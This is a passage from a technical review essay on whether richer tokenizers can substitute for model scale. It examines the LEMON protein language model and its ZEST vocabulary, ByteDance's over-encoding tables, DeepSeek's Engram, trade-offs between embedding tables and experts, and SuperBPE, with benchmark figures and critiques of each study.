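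For the 86% of entries that stand for a single run, the token determines the letters, and the model only has to learn them. For shared entries, the missing letter isn't in the input, so the model can only guess it from the context. Banerjee and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally unsure. With nothing hidden, LEMON's perplexity was 1.94 per residue. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used model from Meta that reads single residues, had a perplexity of 1.45.

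The gap widened when the model had to fill in missing stretches. With 10% of the tokens hidden in contiguous spans, LEMON's perplexity was 16.1 and ESM-2's was 12.5. A blind guess among the 20 amino acids gives 20. LEMON does better than ESM-2 when much more of the protein is hidden, but only at masking levels where ESM-2 does worse than a blind guess. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as robustness to missing context rather than retained knowledge of individual residues, which seems right.

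### The retrieval scores, and models that read structure

For the main test, LEMON was fine-tuned on 59.7 million pairs of protein domains, labeled for whether the two belong to the same group at three levels of the CATH hierarchy. This contrastive fine-tuning pulls the embeddings of related proteins together and pushes those of unrelated proteins apart, which is almost exactly what the search test rewards.

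On SCOPe, an extended version of the SCOP database, LEMON's fold-level AUROC was 0.91 when no two proteins shared more than 10% of their residues, and 0.98 when the limit was 95%. At all six limits tested, it scored higher than every sequence-only model. Its scores were close to those of TM-Vec, which was trained on measurements of how closely pairs of three-dimensional structures overlap.

Even at an AUROC of 0.91, with about 6,700 non-matches per query, the average true match has about 600 wrong proteins ranked above it. For ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, which scored 0.625, the figure is about 2,500. Small differences in these scores deserve little weight, since the complete LEMON scored 0.875 at the fold level in the experiment with the two output heads, while the model card that Team-LEMON published on Hugging Face gives 0.90.

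LEMON also beat SaProt, whose vocabulary encodes a different kind of knowledge. Each SaProt token combines a residue with a description of the protein's shape at that point, produced by a program called Foldseek. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) explains that Foldseek describes each residue by its geometry relative to the residue nearest to it in space, which may be far away along the chain. Foldseek sorts these geometries into a small alphabet, so a three-dimensional structure becomes a string of letters.

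*SaProt*'s documentation gives an example sequence that starts M#EvVpQp, which the tokenizer splits into M#, Ev, Vp and Qp. Capital letters are amino acids, lower-case letters are shapes, and # marks a place where the predicted structure is too uncertain to use. The vocabulary has 446 entries, one for each combination of amino acid and shape plus a few markers. Each amino acid in the sequence still gets its own token, so the vocabulary adds structural information without shortening the sequence, and any advantage it has cannot come from compression.

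SaProt has the same architecture as ESM-2 and learned from about 40 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so comparing the two models is a reasonable test of structure tokens. In *Enhancing the efficiency of protein language models with minimal wetlab data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SaProt, ESM-2 and an older ESM model on a few dozen laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein, and repeated this for 87 sets of measurements. SaProt did best on average and the two ESM models performed about equally well, although the difference in training data could account for some of SaProt's advantage.

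Zitnik Lab's *Protein Structure Tokenization via Geometric Byte Pair Encoding* extends this idea with GeoBPE, a tokenizer that repeatedly merges frequent pairs of backbone shapes, much as byte-pair encoding merges letters, and groups similar shapes under one prototype. Banerjee and colleagues point out that such vocabularies require a structure for every protein the model processes, while LEMON requires only the sequence.

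They also conclude from SaProt's low score that structural knowledge about single residues can't replace what LEMON learned about whole proteins. The comparison doesn't support that, because LEMON had been fine-tuned on 59.7 million labelled pairs for this kind of search and SaProt had not.

### How much of the lead belongs to the tokens

The same objection applies to most of the large models that LEMON beat. The scores before and after fine-tuning roughly indicate how much it matters.

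| Model | Parameters | Fold-level AUROC | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, not fine-tuned | 650 million | 0.625 | 0.054 |
| ESM-2, not fine-tuned | 3 billion | 0.616 | 0.056 |
| LEMON, not fine-tuned | 200 million | 0.636 | 0.051 |
| LEMON, fine-tuned | 200 million | 0.875 | 0.316 |

Before fine-tuning, LEMON was no better at this task than ESM-2. Of its 0.25-point lead in AUROC, 0.24 points appeared during fine-tuning.

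With LEMON's tokens, a model with 200 million parameters matched one with 3 billion. But the larger ESM-2 did no better than the smaller one, and in Ankh, another family of protein models, the version with 450 million parameters scored 0.718 while the version with 1.5 billion scored 0.675. If extra parameters don't improve scores on a test, matching a larger model on that test doesn't show that better tokens have replaced those parameters.

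So the claim depends on comparing LEMON with controls that had the same fine-tuning but different tokens. Banerjee and colleagues trained two at full size. LEMON-BPE has the same architecture, data and fine-tuning as LEMON but uses byte-pair encoding instead of ZEST. ESM2-CFT is the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, fine-tuned end to end on LEMON's labelled pairs with LEMON's output head. LEMON ranks above all sequence-only models, including these two, at every identity ceiling.

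The lead over ESM2-CFT is the best evidence for the claim that informed tokens can replace parameters, because that model had the same labels and more than three times the parameters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer, because ESM-2 also had different pretraining on different data, and a fine-tuning recipe that suits a small model may not suit a larger one. The comparison with LEMON-BPE does isolate the tokenizer, but byte-pair encoding may be a weak baseline for proteins.

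A smaller experiment suggests that it is. Banerjee and colleagues trained nine models with 50-million-parameter encoders, three for each of three tokenizers, on the same 20 million protein sequences. They then fine-tuned each model on the whole domain library, whose sequences they had also used to build the byte-pair vocabulary.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | mAP | First phase (minutes) | Fine-tuning (minutes) |
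|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEST | 32,000 | 0.068 | 305 | 986 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 32,000 | 0.036 | 278 | 1,030 |
| Single residues | 25 | 0.059 | 651 | 1,043 |

ZEST scored almost twice as high as byte-pair encoding, and single residues also scored much higher than byte-pair encoding. ZEST scored 15% higher than single residues, the standard choice for protein models, and took about a quarter less training time. This gain is probably real, since repeated runs varied by only about 0.002, but it is small compared with the sixfold rise in mAP that fine-tuning gave the full-size LEMON.

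These figures may not hold for the full-size LEMON, because all nine small models scored far below its 0.316 and the advantage of good tokens could grow or shrink with model size. The natural next experiment is to put a 200-million-parameter model that reads single residues through both of LEMON's training phases. The evidence so far suggests that the informed vocabulary helps, and that the labelled pairs account for most of the lead over the untuned models.

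### Where the vocabulary and the labels come from

The conserved runs in ZEST and the labels for fine-tuning both come from a library called TEDLH. Claudia Alvarez-Carreño and Anton Petrov, two of LEMON's three authors, helped to build it. In *TEDLH* (2026), they and their colleagues started from domains that other researchers had cut out of structures predicted by AlphaFold. They sorted about 112 million domain sequences by CATH superfamily, clustered the sequences within each superfamily and aligned every cluster. They kept only the profiles that they could link, directly or through intermediates, to an experimentally determined structure in CATH.

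LEMON takes only sequences as input when it is used, but its vocabulary and fine-tuning labels both encode structural knowledge. Three programs that analyze predicted structures set the domain boundaries. A structure-based classification grouped the domains before alignment and also supplied the labels for fine-tuning. Banerjee and colleagues' description of LEMON as learning structural relationships "without any explicit structural supervision" is therefore hard to accept.

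This raises the question of how much of the test LEMON had effectively seen, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Banerjee and colleagues compared the 726,922 domains used in fine-tuning with all the test sets and found no identical sequences. About 10% of the test domains shared at least 70% of their residues with some training domain, and about 2.5% shared at least 90%. In their CATH test, 80.9% of the fold types also occurred in training.

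They reply that this is expected, because the task is to recognise distant members of known folds, not to discover new ones. They also point out that LEMON was fine-tuned on CATH labels, while SCOPe classifies proteins by a different scheme. The first reply describes the task fairly, but it also means that a high score shows LEMON can place new sequences among shapes whose members it has already learned to group, which is a narrower skill than inferring structure from sequence. The change of scheme gives only partial protection, because SCOPe and CATH sort largely the same experimental structures.

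Their remark that the overlap lies well below the identity limits of the tests is less convincing. Those limits apply to pairs of proteins within the test set, so a 10% ceiling guarantees that the test proteins differ from one another but does not limit how closely each resembles something in the training data. Separate scores for the 19.1% of fold types that never occurred in training would address the worry better.

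The ESM2-CFT control helps because it had the same labels and so the same advantage from them. But it cannot remove the overlap that comes through the vocabulary, because only LEMON takes its tokens from the library that supplied the labels.

### Tasks that the vocabulary was not built for

If the tokens supply general knowledge about proteins, LEMON should also do well on other problems. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on several without further training. They compared it with the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and with ProtTucker, a 3-billion-parameter model that, like LEMON, was trained contrastively on CATH labels. Higher scores are better throughout.

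| Task | LEMON (200 million) | ESM-2 (650 million) | ProtTucker (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching proteins whose parts come in a different order | 0.779 | 0.476 | 0.720 |
| Predicting what reaction an enzyme performs | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.878 |
| Predicting molecular function | 0.639 | 0.603 | 0.635 |
| Finding where domains begin and end | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.750 |

These are respectable results for a model a fifteenth the size of ProtTucker. LEMON clearly beats ESM-2 only on proteins with rearranged parts, a task that again depends on matching overall shapes, and ProtTucker also beats ESM-2 easily there. Results on the other three tasks are mixed and fairly close.

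LEMON did much worse on heat resistance. Banerjee and colleagues predicted the temperature at which a protein unfolds from the known temperatures of the proteins most similar to it. For about 24,000 proteins, the rank correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured temperatures was 0.35 with LEMON's embeddings and 0.64 with ESM-2's. The average error was 6.9 °C with LEMON and 4.6 °C with ESM-2.

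Banerjee and colleagues attribute this gap to LEMON's training on fold similarity, which makes its embeddings less sensitive to the fine chemical detail behind heat resistance. That is plausible, and the shared tokens may contribute, since they remove some of that detail before it reaches the model. Banerjee and colleagues also say that models such as ESM benefit from "vastly larger training regimes" on fine-grained tasks in general. If so, scale still matters for knowledge that the vocabulary leaves out.

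### Whether scale was removed or moved

LEMON is smaller than ESM-2 whether or not its vocabulary table is counted. Team-LEMON's model card gives a total of 203.7 million parameters. The table has 32,000 rows of 768 numbers, or 24.6 million parameters, which leaves about 179 million dense parameters, a little over a quarter of the 650 million in ESM-2. Since LEMON also processes 3.3 times fewer tokens, its main network needs roughly a twelfth of the computation per protein.

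Training also took little compute, about 169 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, including about 122 for the first phase. But that figure excludes the earlier work ZEST depends on. AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 214 million proteins, and other researchers then ran the three programs that found 365 million candidate domains in them. Alvarez-Carreño and colleagues clustered and aligned their 112 million sequences and compared the resulting profiles with one another, a job so large that they split it into 39 parts. The labels for fine-tuning took no extra work only because these steps had already produced them.

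TEDLH was also originally built to find remote homologs, by comparing profiles directly. In one comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, HHblits, which compares profiles without a language model, outscored every protein model without contrastive fine-tuning, although Kabir and colleagues had found that language models beat it. The library thus already contained much of what LEMON needs for its main task before any neural network was applied.

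Banerjee and colleagues answer that this is the purpose of the method. They argue that biologists already have the knowledge, so it makes little sense for a model to rediscover it slowly through massive training, and that domain knowledge "belongs at the foundation of a model". Cost partly supports their argument, because one library can serve any number of models and the vocabulary is free to download. If each group trained its own multi-billion-parameter model instead, each would have to pay for its model to learn the same things.

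Protein researchers can make that saving because decades of laboratory work, and then AlphaFold, had already produced a library of structures from which to build a vocabulary. A field without such a library would have to create one before small models could benefit.

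## Replacing parameters with a larger input vocabulary

English text has no counterpart to TEDLH. Nobody has sorted its phrases into families by descent and shape, so developers have little expert knowledge to put into a richer vocabulary. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) argue that this doesn't matter much. They gave a language model table rows for pairs and triples of tokens, without choosing which ones to include, and it matched the loss of a model with 2.5 times as many dense parameters.

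The method depends on enlarging the input table, where a look-up takes almost no computation, without enlarging the output table, which the model must score in full at every step. Developers usually enlarge both together. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026), increasing a small model's ordinary vocabulary from 8,192 to 262,144 entries made it process 2.4 times fewer tokens per second in training, while its bits per byte fell only slightly, from 1.368 to 1.355.

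### Triples going in and triples coming out

Huang and colleagues first trained two networks, one with 2.4 million parameters and one with 85 million, on 20 million strings from an artificial language. The strings had up to 729 characters from an alphabet of three. They were generated by a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that expand symbols into strings of other symbols, as a sentence expands into a subject and a predicate. Each network then generated 10,000 strings, and its score was the share that the grammar allows.

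Cutting the strings into blocks of three characters improved the large network and harmed the small one. To find out why, the researchers went back to one character per step and used triples at only the input or only the output. With triples at the input, the model looks up an embedding for the last three characters at each position, so the string ABCD becomes A, AB, ABC, BCD, and it still predicts one character at a time. With triples at the output, the model reads single characters and predicts the next three jointly, but keeps only the first of them during generation.

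Using triples as input tokens raised the score at both network sizes, while using them as output tokens helped the large network and hurt the small one. Huang and colleagues suggest that richer input embeddings give the network a better description of the context, while a larger output vocabulary makes prediction harder, with 27 possible answers instead of three. Two network sizes and a three-letter alphabet are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result gave them a design to try on real text, in which only the input vocabulary grows.

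### A row for every pair of tokens

The tokenizer in their main experiments has 100,278 entries, which allows about 10 billion pairs and 10^15 triples. No table can hold a row for each, so over-encoding, as they call the method, fixes a number of rows m and computes which one to read. For a pair,

row = (current token + V × previous token) mod m

where V is the size of the ordinary vocabulary and "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Take a toy vocabulary of ten tokens and a table of 32 rows. Token 3 after token 7 gives 3 + 70 = 73, and the remainder is 9. Token 1 after token 4 gives 41, which also leaves 9, so these two pairs share a row. In ZEST two strings share a row because they look like variants of one conserved segment. Here they share it by accident of arithmetic, and the row has to serve both.

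Huang and colleagues limit the damage in two ways. The model always adds the current token's own row, so its input always identifies that token. Adding a table of pairs without that row raised the loss after 50 billion tokens from 2.714 to 2.785, while adding the table with the row lowered it to 2.678. They also cut the table into narrow slices with slightly different numbers of rows, so two pairs that collide in one slice seldom collide in the others.

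The choice of m matters a good deal. With 20 rows in the toy example, token 3 lands in row 13 after token 3, 5, 7 or 9, so the row identifies the previous token only as odd or even. In general, when m is 64 times V, the row depends only on the current token and the previous token's remainder after division by 64. Huang and colleagues deliberately built such a table. It had about 3.2 million rows, the same as a good one, but lowered the loss by 0.012 instead of 0.036. Since the two tables have nearly the same number of parameters, most of the good table's gain must come from knowing which pair occurred, not from the extra parameters.

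Unlike byte-pair encoding, over-encoding does not shorten the text, so the model takes as many steps as before. The whole benefit has to come from better information at each step.

### 400 million against one billion

For the main test, Huang and colleagues trained models with the open OLMo 2 architecture at 151 million, 400 million and 1 billion dense parameters, with and without the extra rows. The two smaller sizes trained on 400 billion tokens and the largest on a trillion, so the researchers compared all three after 400 billion. At that point, the 400-million-parameter model with 12.8 million rows matched the training loss of the 1-billion-parameter model without the extra rows.

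The table also helped the largest of the three models, which has 1 billion parameters. It lowered that model's loss by 0.12 after 400 billion training tokens and by 0.14 after a trillion. With the table, the model reached the baseline's loss with 5.7 times less training, and matched the baseline on five sets of test questions with 2.6 to 3.9 times less.

To see how the gain depends on table size, they varied the rows of a simple pair table on a different model and fitted a formula to the results:

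loss = 2.6754 − 0.0256 × log₁₀(rows)

Each tenfold increase in the number of rows gives the same improvement of 0.0256, but adds ten times as many parameters as the one before. In a model with rows of 1,024 numbers, going from 1.28 million rows to 12.8 million adds about 11.8 billion parameters, and the next tenfold increase would add 118 billion.

The gains on tests were uneven. ByteDance also tried a 36-million-row table on an in-house model. These are some of the scores, in percent.

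| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 39.7 | 49.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 61.3 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 40.6 | 46.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Ape210K (Chinese mathematics problems) | 63.7 | 63.8 |

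The largest gains are on factual questions, as expected if rows for names and set phrases act as a store of facts. Gains on two open models were more modest. The table cut training loss by about the same amount in both (0.082 in the smaller and 0.076 in the larger), but average accuracy on five tests rose by 1.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger. The smaller model's loss on separate web text fell by 0.062, about three quarters of the fall on training text. The match between 400 million and 1 billion parameters is in training loss, so it may slightly overstate the table's benefit.

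### What the label "400M" leaves out

The name "400M" refers only to dense parameters. Huang and colleagues define the size of the extra table as the number of rows times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers the network carries for each token. They do not give the width of the 400M model, but they report 13.1 billion table parameters for another of their models, which implies a width of 1,024. At that width, the two models in the headline comparison have the following sizes, excluding the ordinary vocabulary tables that both have.

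| | Plain 1B model | 400M model with 12.8 million rows |
|---|---|---|
| Dense parameters | 1.0 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Parameters in the pair and triple tables | none | 13.1 billion |
| Numbers read from those tables per token | none | 1,024 |
| Training text | 400 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
| Training computation | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOPs | 0.96 × 10^21 FLOPs |
| Storage at two bytes per parameter | 2 GB | 27 GB |

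The computation row uses the formula C ≈ 6 × N × tokens, where N is the number of dense parameters. The embedding table adds almost nothing to this computation. For each token, the model looks up 1,024 of the table's 13.1 billion stored numbers and passes them through small projection matrices that together have 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, parameters. At two operations per parameter, this takes 2.1 million operations, about 0.4% of the 541 million per token in a forward pass of the model whose table size Huang and colleagues report.

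The larger vocabulary cut dense parameters and computation by about 60% each, but it required much more storage. The model with the table has over 13 times as many parameters as the one it matched, and replacing each dense parameter took about 22 in the table. The table did not reduce the amount of training text in this comparison. If anything, larger tables need more text, because Huang and colleagues found that their gains take longer to appear. Their phrase "no additional cost" is fair for arithmetic but wrong for memory. Moving the table's rows between processors also slowed training, by 4.6% in one of their models and 8.3% in a larger one.

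Huang and colleagues kept the baseline's training settings when they added the table, but settings that suit one kind of model can handicap the other. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) compared plain models of up to 550 million parameters with models that had pair and triple tables, all trained on Polish text printed before 1918. Tuning the learning rate (the size of each correction during training) separately for each kind cut the tables' gain by 34 to 54%. After this tuning, with a table about as large as the network, a 16-million-parameter model matched a plain one 1.34 times its size, and a 349-million-parameter model matched one 1.16 times its size.

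Each parameter in those tables replaced at most a third of a dense parameter. Larger tables replaced more dense parameters in total but fewer per table parameter. Kocur's 47-million-parameter network, with about a billion more parameters in its tables, matched a plain model of 81 million, so each table parameter replaced about 0.03 dense parameters. The same calculation for the ByteDance result gives 0.05. The two studies used very different text and model sizes, so their agreement may be partly luck, but in both, each parameter in a very large table replaced only a few percent of a dense parameter. Kocur's network had a higher loss than a plain model of 107 million.

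Kocur's models were small and trained on one unusual corpus, so the exact figures may not carry over to modern web text, though the tuning problem probably does. At the untuned learning rate, the same 47-million-parameter network had appeared to match a plain model with 99 million.

### The same 2,500 words

Enlarging the input and output vocabularies together also lowers loss. Chung and Kim (2025) traced the source of this improvement in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. They trained models that each had 85 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables, using the same 40 billion characters and vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 entries. To compare the models fairly, they measured loss per word, summing the losses of the tokens in each split word.

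The improvement came almost entirely from the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up about three quarters of the text. Loss on those words fell by roughly 0.1 nats, so the model gave the correct word about 10% more probability. Loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, making the correct word about nine times less likely. Average loss over all words still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, because the rarest words make up so little of the text.

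Chung and Kim attribute the improvement to the text's lower complexity after tokenization. They estimate complexity by multiplying the number of tokens by the bits needed to encode each one from its frequency alone, and with the larger vocabulary this estimate fell from 23.4% to 22.1% of the raw text's size. If they are right, tokenizing with a larger vocabulary captures some of the easy patterns in advance. Giving more common words their own token is a less likely explanation, because the smallest vocabulary already did that for over 95% of the 2,500 common words.

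Chung and Kim then looked at Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data at different sizes. Going from 160 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the loss on the same frequent words from 4.48 to 3.76 nats, and with 6.9 billion it fell to 3.38. They conclude that a larger network and a larger vocabulary have the same benefit.

If so, a larger vocabulary and more parameters should be interchangeable, at least on common words. The evidence supports this only loosely. Common words account for about 75% of the total loss in the vocabulary experiments, so nearly any improvement to a language model would show up mainly there. Increasing the vocabulary eightfold reduced the loss on common words by 0.1 nats, while increasing the parameters about sixfold reduced it by 0.7, though the comparison is rough because the models used different text. Most importantly, the larger networks improved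 on common words without getting worse on rare ones, which a larger vocabulary would also have to do to fully replace parameters.

Over-encoding may avoid this last problem. A rare word is hard to predict when it has its own output token and few training examples, and over-encoding adds no output tokens. This fits the toy grammar, where the larger output vocabulary caused the harm. But this is only a guess, because Huang and colleagues did not break down their loss by word frequency.

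### Tables inside very large models

Most large models now use a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative blocks, called experts, that sends each token through only a few of them. Most parameters are therefore idle at any given step. Adding experts, like adding table rows, lets a model store more without computing more. At this scale, researchers have mostly kept the size of the active network fixed and tested whether the remaining parameters are more useful as experts or as rows. That is an easier test for the table than ByteDance's, in which rows had to make up for a smaller active network.

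*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, tests a module called Engram. Like over-encoding, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to compute which rows of an embedding table to look up. It feeds those rows into layers inside the network instead of adding them at the input, and multiplies each by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context, so the model can suppress a row that doesn't fit.

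The argument for Engram's tables is that they could reduce the number of layers a network needs to work out what a name refers to. In an example from earlier work, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents "Wales" as a country in its first layers, then as a title, and as the person only in the sixth. A table row for the closing words could supply the final meaning at once, freeing those layers for other work. Consistent with this, the internal state at layer 5 of a model with Engram was most similar to the state at about layer 12 of a model without it.

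With total and active parameters fixed, loss was lowest when tables held 20 to 25% of the idle parameters. Tables could hold up to about 60% and the model would do no worse than one with only experts. Past that point the loss rose, and Cheng and colleagues write that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

They then trained four larger models on 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. Test scores are again percentages.

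| | No experts, 4B | Experts only, 27B | Experts and 5.7B table, 27B | Experts and 18.5B table, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The two 27-billion-parameter models are closely matched because the researchers removed 17 of 72 experts to make room for the table. This swap raised every score shown. Tripling the table's size lowered the loss by the same small amount again but did little for MMLU. When the researchers switched the table off in a trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on factual tests, compared with 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had never learned to work without the table, so the drop overstates how much the model needs it,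 but the gap between factual tests and reading comprehension is large and agrees with ByteDance's scores.

Cheng and colleagues also made the table's storage needs easier to meet. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch rows from its ordinary memory before the network needs them. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%.

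Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* that larger embedding tables beat extra experts only once a model already has many experts, and they advise giving tables no more than half of all parameters. The tables' advantage lasted longer in larger models. In models with 280 million active parameters, tables consistently lost to experts once total parameters passed 30 times the active ones, but with 1.3 billion active parameters they still led at 50 times. The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, later released a model with over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in embeddings.

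In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found less benefit from exchanging experts for tables at a fixed total. The swap lowered the loss slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197 at best, and brought no clear gain on tests. DeepSeek's swap had lowered loss by a similarly small amount, so the two teams' results differ mainly in test performance. Qwen's scores vary by about a point between table sizes with no pattern, which suggests that single-run differences of that size mean little, though DeepSeek's five-point gain on BBH is harder to dismiss.

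When the Qwen Team kept all the experts and added tables, test scores rose, but unevenly. Loss fell steadily as the tables grew, from 1.585 without tables to 1.526 with tables holding 200 times as many entries as the ordinary vocabulary. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 59.2% to 65.1% with the smallest table but fell to 63.0% with the largest, while the C-Eval score kept rising, from 66.9% to 74.9%. The team therefore treats tables and experts as serving different purposes. Its model has 125 billion parameters in the main network, 6 billion of them active per token, and another 51 billion in tables stored outside the accelerator's memory.

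## The view that tokenizers mainly save computation

Over-encoding and Engram enrich each token without shortening the sequence, whereas ordinary tokenizers may help mainly by shortening it. On this view, a tokenizer can't replace scale, because it helps by reducing the computation that scale requires.

*Efficient pretraining with token superposition*, from the AI lab Nous Research, attributes a large part of subword tokens' advantage over bytes at equal computation to shorter sequences. It calls pretraining efficiency "at least partly a throughput problem". The paper relies partly on work by Gigant and colleagues, who simulated a tokenizer's fourfold higher text throughput inside a byte-level model.

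### Shorter sentences and better translations

Gallé (2019), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of BPE*, offered an early version of the argument. Byte-pair encoding was by then the standard tokenizer for machine translation, but nobody had explained well why it worked. Gallé hypothesized that, of two vocabularies of the same size, the one that covers a sentence with fewer tokens gives the better translation.

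Byte-pair encoding belongs to a family of compression algorithms that build a dictionary of repeated strings, so Gallé could test the idea with other algorithms from that family. One adds the string with the highest product of length and frequency at each step, much as ZEST ranks protein segments. Another adds the longest repeated string, a third builds its dictionary in a single pass, and a baseline picks repeated strings at random. Every vocabulary had either 16,000 or 32,000 entries.

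Gallé trained two kinds of translation network on about 330,000 Japanese-English and 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, with five runs per setting. Vocabularies that needed fewer tokens to encode the text generally gave translations closer to the human ones. Byte-pair encoding translated well and compressed nearly as well as the best algorithm in the comparison.

This suggests that compression matters, but it doesn't yet support the argument about budgets. Each network made 150 passes over the same sentences, so shorter sequences can't have helped by letting it train on more text. Shorter sequences may have made the relations between words easier to learn, or the vocabularies that compressed best may just have had better-trained entries.

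Gallé also reported an exception in which letting tokens cross the spaces between words made sequences even shorter but translations worse. Gallé suggested that the training settings, chosen to suit ordinary byte-pair encoding, might be the cause, or that word boundaries carry useful knowledge that compression doesn't capture.

### Tokens longer than a word

Most tokenizers still split text at spaces before they merge anything, which limits how few tokens can encode a text. In *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), a byte-pair vocabulary of 200,000 entries averaged 4.45 bytes per token on an English corpus. Even a vocabulary that contained every word in the corpus could not exceed 4.68, the average length of a word. Choosing entries better would not help much either, because the best existing methods are often within 1% of the shortest possible encoding, according to Pickled ML.

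SuperBPE gets past this limit by building the vocabulary in two stages. It starts with ordinary byte-pair encoding, with no merges across spaces. Once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, it also allows merges across spaces, so frequent phrases such as "by the way" and "in the long run" become single tokens. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with byte-pair encoding and 7 with SuperBPE.

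The order of the stages matters because merging that ignores spaces from the start tends to produce tokens that join the end of one word to the start of the next, and these early merges block better ones later. A vocabulary built this way compresses text less well than SuperBPE's. Such tokens may also have contributed to Gallé's exception.

With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, and merging across spaces allowed after the first 80,000, SuperBPE averages 6.63 bytes per token and uses 33% fewer tokens than byte-pair encoding. It also wastes fewer entries on rare strings. Encoding 99% of the corpus takes 90% of SuperBPE's vocabulary, compared with 57% for byte-pair encoding. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that SuperBPE is slower to build because merging across spaces requires the running text, while ordinary byte-pair encoding can work from a table of distinct words and their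 counts. Liu and colleagues needed a few hours on 100 processors, which is negligible beside the compute needed to train a large model.

They then trained three models with the same amount of computation and a context window of about 18,260 bytes. For the SuperBPE models, they switched stages when the vocabulary reached 180,000 entries, which compresses text slightly less but gave the best test scores.

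| | Byte-pair encoding, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.1 billion | 8.1 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Bytes per token | 4.46 | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| Context window in tokens | 4,096 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Text read in training | 1.43 trillion bytes | 2.02 trillion bytes | 1.45 trillion bytes |
| Average score on 30 tasks | 39.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Bits per byte | 0.7465 | 0.7482 | 0.7445 |

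The smaller SuperBPE model was trained on 41% more text than the baseline and needs 27% less computation to run. The larger one was trained on about the same amount of text as the baseline and uses the computation saved by its tokenizer for 3 billion more parameters. Both scored four points higher than the baseline on average.

The gains were concentrated in multiple-choice tests, where the smaller SuperBPE model led by 9.7 points on average. On MMLU it scored 44.7% against the baseline's 36.5%. Scores on most other tasks barely changed, though accuracy at guessing the last word of a story fell from 77.0% to 70.6%. SuperBPE's bits per byte were also slightly worse than the baseline's. Liu and colleagues traced this to very common words such as "the", "of" and "to", which the baseline predicts easily and which SuperBPE mostly absorbs into longer tokens. Without those three words, SuperBPE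 was ahead by 0.02 bits per byte.

### Where the four points came from

SuperBPE's *Frequently Asked Questions* (July 2025) reports a follow-up experiment suggesting that something other than reading more text explains the smaller SuperBPE model's improvement. The team trained two more models, one with byte-pair encoding and a window of 3,000 tokens and one with SuperBPE and a window of 4,096. All four 8-billion-parameter models used batches of 1,024 windows and about the same computation, so those with shorter windows trained for 107,982 steps instead of 76,543.

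Both models with the shorter window did better than both with the longer one, regardless of tokenizer. The byte-pair model with 3,000 tokens had read only about 1.48 trillion bytes, hardly more than the original baseline, so extra text doesn't explain its improvement. The team's explanation is that more steps on smaller batches make better use of the same computation.

The tokenizer still matters, because 3,000 SuperBPE tokens hold as much text as 4,096 ordinary ones, while the byte-pair model's window had to be shortened to 13,376 bytes. But the gain in test scores came from the training schedule, so the main benefit of the longer tokens is that they require less computation. This claim is smaller than the original paper's, but the evidence supports it better.

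The savings grow with the length of the text. For a network of width D reading L tokens, the team estimates the computation as

4 × D × L² + 40 × D² × L

The first term is attention and the second is everything else. If SuperBPE makes the sequence 1.5 times shorter, the first term falls by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, and the second by a factor of 1.5. For a model with D = 4,096 and a baseline window of 4,096 tokens, the second term dominates and the total falls by 35%. With a window of 128,000 tokens, attention dominates and the total falls by 50%. The saving can't exceed 56% at this compression.

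### Changing the compression rate and nothing else

In the same follow-up, the best byte-pair model at a fixed training budget had trained on 22 tokens per parameter and the best SuperBPE model on 15, about 30% fewer. SuperBPE tokens hold correspondingly more text, so both models had trained on roughly 100 bytes per parameter. This hints at how to divide a training budget between model size and data, a question that Limisiewicz and colleagues, including Alisa Liu of the SuperBPE team, investigated systematically in May 2026.

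The experiment first had to change the compression rate without changing anything else. With byte-pair encoding, longer tokens usually require a larger vocabulary and therefore larger tables, so the experiment used the Byte Latent Transformer. In this design, a small encoder reads single bytes and combines them into groups, a large main network processes one position per group, and a small decoder predicts the individual bytes. A new group starts where the next byte is hard to predict. Raising the threshold for "hard" makes the groups longer without changing the number of parameters.

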